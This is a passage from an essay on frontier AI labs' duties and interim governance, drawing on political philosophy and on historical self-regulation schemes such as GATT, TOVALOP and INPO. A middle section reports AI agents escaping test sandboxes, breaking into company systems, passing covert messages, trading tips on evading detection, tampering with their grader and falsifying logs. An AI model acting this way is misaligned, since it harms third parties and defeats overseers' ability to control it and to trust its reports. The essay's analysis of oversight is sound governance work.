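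*Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature* rejects the argument. It holds that provisional ownership is logically impossible, so it cannot create a duty to set up a state, and that public law may conflict with freedom more than private law does. The first objection matters little for AI, because the case for common rules there rests on danger to people who never agreed to be bound by anyone's judgement. The second is harder to dismiss, because an authority able to stop any lab in the world could abuse that power.

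John Rawls argued for a similar duty on different grounds in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His natural duty of justice requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. It also requires them to help establish just arrangements that do not exist yet, at least when they can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". Rawls calls the duty natural because people have it even if they have not promised anything or taken a job.

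The cost proviso applies only to the second part. A lab may therefore decline to bankrupt itself campaigning for a fair safety law, but once the law exists, it can't cite the proviso as a reason to disobey. A lab also shouldn't count all the profits it would lose under the law as a cost of supporting it. If it did, the companies that most needed regulation would have the weakest duty to help bring it about.

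Klosko, in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, finds Rawls's arguments for the duty to build institutions sketchy and unsatisfactory. Valentini (2021), in *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances*, accepts the duty but argues that it becomes less demanding as more people fail to comply. If so, it is least demanding when institutions are in the worst state. Valentini concludes that people's obligations then rest mostly on another natural duty, beneficence, the duty to help others. For frontier AI, this changes a lab's reason to act more than what it must do. The lab would still have to help build a regulator, but mainly because people are in danger, and it could not cite its rivals' indifference as proof that little was required of it.

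### Who should do the building

The philosopher Henry Shue (1988) argues in *Mediating Duties* that helping people one at a time is not enough, and that institutions should stand between those who have duties and those who have rights. Protecting even a right not to be attacked takes money and labour, which are very unevenly spread. Institutions can divide the work efficiently and give people some respite from demands that would otherwise never end. Where no suitable institution exists, creating one is among the most important duties people have.

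Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, objects that Shue's argument for basic rights implies a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that Shue wants to protect. An AI inspectorate would need much narrower powers, but it would need them in many countries, so some of the worry remains. The strength of a duty also depends partly on how specific it is, and Mieth (2012) thinks duties to secure social rights are strong only where adequate institutions exist. A duty to support AI safety legislation is vague, but it becomes more specific when there is a bill that a lab can endorse, oppose or offer to amend.

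It is usually states that build institutions. O'Neill's *Agents of Justice* (2001) examines the common assumption that states are the primary agents of justice and everyone else is secondary. Williams's *Ranking Agents of Justice* (2018) explains that primary agents can determine how principles of justice become institutions, while secondary agents contribute by complying with primary agents' demands. O'Neill stresses how much other agents can contribute when a state is weak. Caney treats "primary" and "secondary" as roles that an agent can take on or give up, which suits an interim period better than a permanent ranking. Dryzek and Tanasoca's *Agents of Justice* (2021) argues that O'Neill's account neglects the obstacles to applying abstract principles in practice. It adds "formative" agents, who help give those principles a definite shape. The people who decide what counts as passing a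 safety test play a similar role.

The United States has the coercive power of a strong state, and in June 2026 it used export controls to end public access to two Anthropic models. But it is short of the information and skills needed to evaluate a frontier model. A lab should therefore offer its government knowledge, access and trained people. The lab has no comparable reason to take over the government's power to coerce.

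Williams imagines people gathered outside a burning building with no firefighter among them. The strongest bystander seems the natural rescuer, unless someone in the crowd started the fire. A frontier lab is strong and also helped start the fire, so it should be among the first to attempt a rescue. That gives it a duty to enter the building, but no right to give the other bystanders orders.

### Promotional, mimicking and direct duties

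In *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, the political theorist Elizabeth Cripps asks what a person must do when "we" should have acted together on climate change and have not. She distinguishes duties to promote collective action (such as campaigning for a carbon tax), to mimic what a fair collective scheme would have required (such as flying less), and to protect people or reduce the harm directly (such as helping to pay for a village's flood defences).

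Cripps puts promotional duties first on grounds of efficiency, fairness and effectiveness, and direct duties supplement them. Mimicking is usually appropriate only as a means of fulfilling one of the other two duties. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, starts from a similar collective account of responsibility but argues that it can give individuals a primary duty to cut their own emissions.

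Whether or not the ranking is right for climate change, it fits a large AI lab less well than it fits a person deciding whether to fly. One traveller's emissions are a tiny part of the total, whereas one of five leading labs might create a fifth of the danger. A lab that adopts the safeguards a good law would require is mimicking, but it also protects people directly. Adopting them also makes the lab's lobbying more believable, because people may suspect that a company that asks for compulsory audits but refuses a voluntary one expects the law to fail.

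### One spare million dollars

In an invented example, a lab can spend a million dollars on either its own safeguards or support for legislation. Five equal labs together cause 500 units of expected harm a year, or 100 each. Spending the money on safeguards would cut the lab's own harm by 5%, or 5 units, for one year. A law would cut all five labs' harm by 20%, or 100 units a year. Supporting the law is the better use of the money if it raises the law's chance of passing by more than *s* ÷ *L*, where *s* is the harm the safeguards would avoid and *L* is the harm the law would avoid while it lasted.

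| Who spends the money | Harm avoided by own safeguards | Harm avoided by the law | Rise in the law's chances needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five labs, law lasts one year | 5 | 100 | 5 percentage points |
| One of five labs, law lasts four years | 5 | 400 | 1.25 points |
| The same lab with a serious security hole, which causes 40% of its harm | 40 | 400 | 10 points |
| One of a hundred equal developers, law lasts four years | 0.25 | 400 | About 0.06 points |

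The last row shows why Cripps's ranking is attractive for small actors. They can do little by changing their own conduct, so even a tiny influence on the law is worth more. A large lab can achieve more by changing its own conduct, particularly if its security is poor.

But a lab with a serious security flaw should fix it even if spending the same money on lobbying would reduce risk more, just as a driver with faulty brakes must repair them before donating to a road-safety campaign. The lab has money to spare for lobbying only after it has met duties of this kind.

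After that, Kant, Rawls and Shue all point towards legislation, and Rawls's proviso does not excuse a large lab, because a million dollars is a small sum for such a company. Caney would ask how much influence the lab really has. Nobody can measure a rise of 1.25 percentage points in a bill's chances, and a lab whose meetings with senators go well will probably overestimate its effect. It may also claim to be supporting legislation while spending the money to weaken the bill.

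*Individual climate justice duties* (Cripps, 2020) offers a more practical way to choose. People should work out how everyone motivated to help could best combine their efforts, find the role where their own skills and position matter most, adjust for others' likely mistakes, and change course as the facts change. In Cripps's example, 50 people are stranded on an island before a storm, and 20 people on the mainland could rescue them in one big boat or several small ones. The big boat is more likely to succeed but is useless in certain weather. Someone good at repairing big boats should still prepare a small one if everybody else has gone to the big boat.

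If other labs are already paying for lobbyists, measurement may be the neglected need. Khan found that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control, and a law cannot require a test that nobody knows how to run. A lab could give its million to an independent group to develop such tests and publish them. Its own engineers could use the results at once and a regulator could use them later, which would remove part of the conflict between the two kinds of duty. The lab should not control the findings, because it would then be paying to design the tests used to judge it.

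### What entitles a company to make rules for others

A company needs no special permission to adopt strict rules for itself or to recommend them to its rivals. The difficulty begins when it penalizes rivals that don't follow them. Five leading labs might set up a council to test models and agree to cut off cloud services to any developer that fails. A start-up that never joined would then have to find another supplier or obey the council, though nobody elected its members or the scientists who write its tests.

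Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution is legitimate when its officials are morally justified in making rules and attaching consequences to them, and when the people subject to the rules have "content-independent" reasons to comply or at least not to interfere. A club member who agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule that seems pointless. A start-up may have a good reason to pass the labs' test because it catches dangerous models, but that reason depends on the test's content, so it doesn't give the start-up a reason to accept whatever test the council writes next.

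Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set the standard below full justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and progress towards it needs working institutions in the meantime. They ask for three substantive qualities:

- Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of human rights.
- Comparative benefit means that it provides something people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of transition.
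- Institutional integrity means that its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals. The United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq failed badly here, since more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

An institution can have each of these qualities to a greater or lesser degree, and they count together toward its legitimacy. One that lacks a quality may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. The labs' council could do quite well on all three. It might prevent disasters that no one else was preventing and apply its tests to its own members as strictly as to outsiders.

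But outsiders would struggle to know whether it did. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also want institutions to give outsiders the information needed to judge them, and to let outsiders contest the terms on which the institutions are accountable. The World Bank was highly accountable for years, but to its biggest donors. A council that answered only to the five labs would have the same defect. When an institution persistently withholds information, Buchanan and Keohane would presume the worst, as a buyer does when the seller of a used car won't let a mechanic look at it. They allow exceptions to openness, and details of a faster training method would be a reasonable one. But an independent evaluator must then see the details, as METR did at Anthropic, and should be able to report a disagreement publicly.

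The council would do worst on consent. Buchanan and Keohane presume that bodies such as the World Trade Organization are illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to them. In a later talk on governance and legitimacy, Keohane adapted the standards to places without strong government or genuine democratic publics. The leading American labs cannot claim to work in such a place, because they have a legislature they could ask. Its failure to pass a bill does not amount to consent to rule by companies.

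A lab does not acquire authority merely by being the only actor with the money and skill. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for the similar mistake of assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Expertise entitles scientists to a hearing, but it does not by itself entitle them to impose rules on others. They may agree to restrict their own work, as molecular biologists did after meeting at Asilomar in 1975. Until a legislature acts, the labs' council could justifiably share tests, publish results and impose agreed penalties on members who joined freely. Cutting off outsiders would need a much stronger case, such as clear evidence of an imminent disaster that no government could stop in time.

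### Capture, entrenchment and the crowding out of law

Critics can accept all this and still expect interim bodies to go wrong. Capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulator. A body created by the industry starts out captured unless outsiders have enough votes to overrule the founders and its income does not depend on pleasing those founders. An industry body need not be useless, since shipping companies have run their own schemes for oil spills and nuclear companies have run theirs for reactor safety. But AI labs compete for the same customers, and a test can easily favour the products of the lab that wrote it.

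Entrenchment can happen without bad faith. A $5 million audit would barely affect a leading lab but could force a start-up to close. The surviving companies then arrange their work around the audit and auditors build businesses on it, so both have reasons to resist a replacement. Even a good interim body can become hard to wind down. Hickey, Meijers and colleagues (2021), in *The agents of justice*, suggest that people who voluntarily take on a task may create legitimate expectations that it would be wrong to disappoint. For example, hospitals that relied on a council's safety warnings could fairly complain if the warnings suddenly stopped.

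The third objection is that voluntary rules crowd out law by making it look unnecessary. Technology executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House on the day Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill in the Senate. The timing is some evidence for the objection, but Cruz gave other reasons, and the bill might have failed anyway. Voluntary practice can also prepare the way for law. Several labs published safety frameworks before California required them, which gave legislators something to copy and made it harder for companies to claim they couldn't do it. An interim body is more likely to help if it publicly asks for a law from the start, but it obstructs legislation if it cites its own existence as a reason for Congress to wait.

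### Two provisional organisations

In late 1944, delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago to plan civil aviation after the war. They agreed on a permanent convention, but it could not take effect until 26 states had ratified it. To cover the gap, they also signed an interim agreement, which created the Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization and gave it technical and advisory functions. The interim period could last at most three years, and would end sooner if the permanent convention came into force or another conference made different arrangements. The interim agreement took effect in June 1945. The convention came into force about 22 months later, on April 4, 1947, and the permanent organisation took over.

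A permanent trade institution took much longer to create. In 1947, 23 countries negotiated tariff cuts in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). They expected an International Trade Organization to follow and began applying the agreement provisionally on January 1, 1948, so as not to lose the cuts while they waited. Most of the GATT's general trade rules were to give way once the new organisation's charter took effect, but it never did. The US Congress did not approve the charter, and the Truman administration gave up seeking approval in December 1950. The GATT had a trigger for the handover but no final date, and it stayed in provisional use until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, 47 years after it began.

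Some of the temporary compromises also lasted for decades. Governments had promised to apply many of the rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed. The United States could therefore keep imposing duties on subsidised imports under an old law, without showing that the imports had injured an American industry, until it changed its law in 1979.

Interim authority also had successes in trade, where the GATT's members held eight rounds of negotiations and cut industrial tariffs enormously. If the agreement had expired after three years, there would have been nothing to replace it. The GATT had a good claim to support for most of its existence under Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit. Aviation had an easier start than trade because governments had already signed the treaty that would create the permanent body, and they were giving the provisional one little power.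 The provisional body's three-year limit probably mattered less than everyone knowing what would replace it.

Frontier AI looks more like trade. No signed treaty for an AI inspectorate is awaiting ratification, and the countries that would have to sign one are rivals. Anyone designing an interim body should therefore expect it to last longer than its founders intend.

### Conditions for a defensible interim arrangement

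The founders should set both an event and a date for ending the arrangement. The event might be the opening of a regulator with legal authority to test models, and the date might be three years away. If the date comes first, the arrangement should lapse unless someone other than its operators renews it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could show their continuing consent to an international institution by periodically reaffirming its treaty, and participating governments could do the same for a council of labs. A lapse would end the council's authority over its members, but each lab would still have a first-order duty to keep its own models safe, so the tests could continue.

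Outside scrutiny of the council has to begin on the first day, because a body that has worked in private for two years will have habits and records to protect. Evaluators, journalists and affected companies should be able to see its rules, its votes and the reasons for them. Someone with no stake in the labs should be able to inspect what the council keeps secret. A start-up that fails a test should be able to appeal to people who do not work for its competitors.

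Reversibility means that a later authority can undo what the interim body did. A council can lift a delay, rewrite a test or readmit a developer, but it cannot recall a model whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded, and it might never revive a company it had ruined. Interim bodies should avoid steps that are hard to undo unless the effects of waiting would be even harder to undo, as they might be if a dangerous model were about to become public. They should also avoid exclusive long-term contracts for chips or testing services, which would limit a future regulator's choices.

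An interim body has a duty to hand over its authority because its claim to make rules rests on the lack of a better alternative. That claim weakens once a competent institution can take over without unreasonable expense or disruption. The interim body should keep its records in a form its successor can use, let its staff move there, and keep operating alongside the new regulator long enough that nobody who depends on its warnings loses them.

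A successor that is lawful but not very good is a difficult case. Congress might create an AI board with full legal authority but only a handful of evaluators, while the labs' council employs two hundred. The council should give the board the power to decide and lend it the evaluators, even if the council's members are tempted to carry on because they think the board is not yet competent. They might be right that it has too few evaluators, but they would be judging their own replacement, and the GATT shows how long an interim arrangement can last. If the board then set a weak standard, each lab could still hold its own models to a stricter one and say publicly why it thought the law should change.

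## What AI companies owe

Until competent institutions exist, AI companies have the heaviest duties. They create the risk by training the models. They also know the most about it, because they see the training runs, test results and near misses first. They have the most direct control too, since a lab can halt a training run within hours, while a legislature needs months to pass a law and an investor can usually only ask the lab to stop.

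These grounds support different duties. Because a lab controls its model, it has a duty of restraint and should not train, run or release a system that it cannot show to be reasonably safe. It also has a duty to disclose what it knows, since nobody else can prepare for a danger that only the lab has seen. A lab earns money when it judges its own model safe enough to sell, so it owes the public an outside check on that judgement. It should also support rules that can bind its rivals, because it cannot bind them itself.

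The duties can conflict. A lab that finds its model can help someone make a pathogen shouldn't publish the conversation that proves it, but it can still tell the government and the other labs, and withhold the model while they decide what to do. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a procedure of this kind for models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer would pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. A lab needs its rivals' cooperation for them to pause, but it can pause its own work and warn them without anyone's agreement.

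### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the limits on their network access. They passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tampered with the program that graded them and falsified the logs of their actions. No person directed the individual steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes these facts from a brief that the UN's scientific panel on AI published on September 21.

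OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents adapted much faster. OpenAI deleted their message board and rebuilt the service they relied on, but they had set up a new board within days of the tests restarting.

The engineers deserve some leniency, because large computer systems produce odd traffic all the time and most of it means nothing. But they had full access to the systems and still took about two months, so an outside inspector or a government office would probably have taken longer. A lab can assign someone to investigate strange signals, with the authority to suspend a test until there is an explanation, even though it cannot promise to understand every signal at once.

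OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, but *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said nothing about an earlier episode. Agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to swap tips on evading restrictions and detection. Outside researchers found this out later. A company may miss the meaning of a signal partly through bad luck, but it chooses whether to disclose an incident it knows about. OpenAI's silence left other labs without a warning they could have used.

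Anthropic's response to a rival's July disclosure shows how useful such a warning can be. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models got onto the internet from an outside contractor's test environment and broke into the live systems of real organisations. It apparently already had evidence of these break-ins but recognised it only after the disclosure prompted it to look. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Meta has also reported a case in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

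Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts offer limited reassurance, because a search finds only what the searchers know how to recognise, and the harm from one incident depends on how capable the model is. The UN panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He acknowledges less severe incidents at Anthropic and thinks every frontier company, not only OpenAI, should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it.

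### What Anthropic promised in September

Amodei published the essay on September 12. It contains a plan of three steps, only one of which Anthropic committed to taking by itself.

That commitment was to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to the lab. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. According to Nolan, they have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and may publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

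The rest of the plan consists of requests. Amodei asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The companies would need governments' support because some useful forms of agreement raise legal difficulties. He also asks democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with matters in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

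Evaluators can verify that a lab is slowing down, but their presence doesn't make it slow down. In September, Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch but left the pace of the field to a future agreement. It began to hold back on its own in late November, when it paused general releases of new advanced models.

Amodei also argues that slowing down would be more useful now than in 2023, when a pause was first proposed. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, he says, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in informative ways, and he thinks another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. A lab that delays for this reason also owes an account of how it used the time. A three-month delay would achieve little if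 the safety team stayed the same size and the engineers spent it preparing a larger training run.

The other labs made different levels of commitment in their replies. Sam Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to any specific action.

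By November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed that Congress require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a managed pace for the field. This proposal partly meets the duty to support binding rules, but a lab also has to keep supporting them when a bill contains details it dislikes.

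The evaluators' freedom to publish is less certain, because Anthropic redacted a lot of evidence from METR's October assessment. If such redactions become normal, evaluators will be able to publish their conclusions without editorial control, but little of the evidence for them. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting a second outside reviewer, chosen by someone else, see each redaction and report whether it was justified.

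### Evaluators and supervisors

An evaluator who discovers something alarming can warn the company or tell the public, but can do nothing more if the chief executive carries on. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the main weakness of current plans, and want companies to accept supervisors who can stop the work.

They ask everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

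- Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

Each answer needs the name of the person responsible for the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that somebody has used or tested, so a statement of values would not count. A lab that has never stopped anything may say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most informative number to be how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, because a good objection often makes stopping unnecessary.

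Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three features his plan leaves out. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in a sequence everyone knows in advance. The supervisor can also intervene directly, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. For AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs pay into a common fund run by an independent body, which would pay the supervisors. A supervisor could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The person holding this power would not report to the chief executive. No new law is necessary, since a lab can grant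 the power by contract.

If such a supervisor had been at OpenAI in May, an evaluator worried about the strange traffic could have written a report, while the supervisor could have suspended the tests until somebody explained it. But the power to stop work depends on good monitoring. The supervisor would first have had to see that the traffic mattered, and OpenAI's own engineers did not.

A supervisor may also have the power to intervene and not use it. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest measures, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor at a lab would face similar pressure. Stopping a launch might cost the company billions of dollars over a suspicion that turned out to be wrong, and the supervisor would have to defend the decision to people who knew more about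 the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the emergency stop expire quickly unless the independent body extended it, give the lab a fast appeal, and record the supervisor's decisions both to act and not to act.

Under a proposal for two clocks, a lab would publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab finishes a model every 45 days and that its only review team needs 60 days for each. In 360 days the lab builds eight models and the team reviews six, so the backlog grows by about two models a year. The lab could hire a second team, slow down, or review less thoroughly, and the published figures would help outsiders notice if it chose the last without saying so. The clocks show when review has fallen behind development, but they don't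 measure safety, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it was.

A lab could publish the clocks, and the names of those who can stop a decision, next week. Accepting a stop is harder, because a lab that does so alone may lose ground to rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of labs have signed, as many treaties do. Even then, a lab facing the loss of years of work could leave the contract or move the project to a country the contract does not reach. They concede that a contract "will not hold the unwilling" and that lasting oversight needs a law.

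The paper's evidence is suggestive. It lists fifty older checks on power, from football referees to product recalls, and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But its authors chose the examples and ranked them by how familiar they are to general readers, so the list would leave out rules that one party adopted and everyone soon forgot. Three of its authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends. The distinction between evaluating and supervising is still useful because it gives people a specific question to ask about any promise a lab makes.

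### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is the broadest such promise so far. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The signatories were the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should establish for their frontier models:

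- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
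- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The five rival labs and their main chip supplier also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards, which is roughly the first step that a collectivisation duty requires.

The description of the layers uses "should", which usually indicates a recommendation in a contract or statute, whereas "shall" or "must" normally creates an obligation. The signatories nevertheless committed themselves to the measures, so they cannot fairly treat them as mere advice. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and in one sense he was right, because a promise creates a moral duty. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and although it raises the possibility of turning the measures into law later, it does not commit anyone to doing so.

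The accord also has no obvious enforcer. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name somebody to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. It is unclear whether the force will police the accord. If it does, it will have no breach of law to punish when a company merely ignores one of the layers.

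David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also used the word "start" and said the accord was one "the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*).

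Critics object to how much the pact leaves to the companies. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the central complaint that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A lab might hire an auditor to examine its controls against biological misuse but leave out the test environments from which agents escape. The computer scientist Robin Jia told Rugaber and colleagues that recent hacking incidents were a reason to put less faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, was more favourable and saw the pact as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including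 in safety.

Sacks has a point about forward-looking responsibility. Six companies have publicly agreed that certain jobs are theirs, including monitoring their models, so none of them can now say that those jobs were somebody else's. But they have accepted no new backward-looking responsibility. Under the accord, a company that skips its audit owes no compensation and faces no penalty. If Sacks means that the question of responsibility is closed, he is claiming far more than the companies agreed to.

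The accord also only partly settles who can say no, since none of its layers lets an outsider stop anything. Inside the company, the board committee comes closest to having that power because directors can overrule a chief executive, but they meet only occasionally and depend on what others tell them. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. If so, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger but lacked someone the executives could not ignore. Another internal team will help only if its warnings reach such a person.

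### Whether labs keep their promises

The accord is too recent to judge by its results, but it closely resembles an earlier set of promises. In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of these called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Other companies joined later, bringing the total to sixteen.

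In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments down into detailed criteria and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The average on that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

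A company that scores zero may still have protected its models, because the method doesn't count undisclosed work, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But a public commitment is meant to be something people can rely on, and the public can't tell whether a company that says nothing is careful or careless. A company could solve most of this problem by letting an outside security firm confirm that it meets a named standard, without publishing how.

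The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, which grades companies against what a panel of outside experts thinks they ought to do. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which includes its plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. A low grade may mean that a lab broke a promise or that it promised too little.

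Both studies can also miss changes to the promises themselves. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause unilaterally with narrower commitments in February 2026, and an assessor who scores the company against its current policy would find nothing wrong. In a fair test, assessors would keep the old wording on record and ask the lab to justify the difference.

The results suggest that voluntary commitments influence behaviour, since companies that ignored them entirely would be unlikely to average half marks. But companies seem to comply most where compliance is visible or cheap. Publishing a report on a new model brings good publicity, while serious security is expensive and impresses few customers.

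### Tanker owners and oil spills

Other dangerous industries have regulated themselves before adequate laws existed, with very different results. In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. International law gave the British and French governments no clear way to recover their clean-up costs. In January 1969, while states were still negotiating a treaty, seven oil companies signed TOVALOP, an agreement under which tanker owners promised to reimburse governments for these costs. The initial limit was $100 per ton of the ship's size or $10 million, whichever was less.

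Within a few years TOVALOP covered most of the world's tankers. Members had to show that they could pay, generally through insurance. In 1971 oil companies added a scheme, funded by cargo owners, that provided further compensation if the ship was covered by the agreement. That gave oil companies a reason to prefer member ships, which put pressure on shipowners to join.

The first treaty on liability for oil pollution took effect in 1975, and a treaty setting up an international compensation fund followed in 1978. Many countries were slow to join, so the voluntary scheme continued alongside the treaties. It lasted about 28 years, much longer than an emergency measure usually should, and closed in February 1997, after stronger versions of the treaties had come into force and could replace it.

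TOVALOP succeeded at a fairly easy task, because oil slicks are visible and a government knows whether it has been paid. The scheme dealt with the consequences of spills but did little directly to make tankers safer. Frontier labs could copy it for moderate harms. For instance, they could jointly promise to compensate any organisation that a lab's agents break into during testing, without requiring the victim to prove negligence in court. Such a scheme would be of little use in a catastrophe that overwhelmed every insurer.

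### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants realised that another accident at any one of them might end the whole industry, and before the end of the year they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because of this shared risk.

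INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, many on loan from other operators, to inspect each plant's equipment and observe how its staff work. It then rates the plant. For years, INPO's president announced the ratings privately to the assembled chief executives, so an executive whose plant did badly had to face competitors who knew it. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the ratings when setting premiums.

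Embarrassment did not always get companies to act. During the 1980s, INPO complained repeatedly to managers at the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and got little response. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. INPO had understood the problem for some time, but the company acted only after a regulator with the power to close the plant had done so.

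American plants became more reliable over the following two decades and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. The regulator had also tightened its rules after 1979, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. INPO and the regulator probably made each other more effective. Industry inspectors could notice bad habits that a government checklist would miss, and managers listened to them partly because the government might step in next.

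Two differences make INPO hard to copy for AI. American power companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so an operator could teach a neighbour how to run a reactor safely without losing customers. A lab that shares a better training method may lose customers to its rivals. INPO also kept its ratings secret to encourage frankness, so the public had to trust that someone was acting on them. That was tolerable while a regulator with its own inspectors also checked the plants. Without such a regulator, secret ratings would leave the public unable to judge whether labs were operating safely.

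### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental principles that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to improve continuously, listen to their neighbours and prevent pollution. For many years the association did not require outside verification or expel companies that fell short.

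In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the promises made under Responsible Care made a difference. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to compare thousands of chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each facility's size and type of production. Members of Responsible Care were reducing their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argue that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want the reputation but don't intend to do the work.

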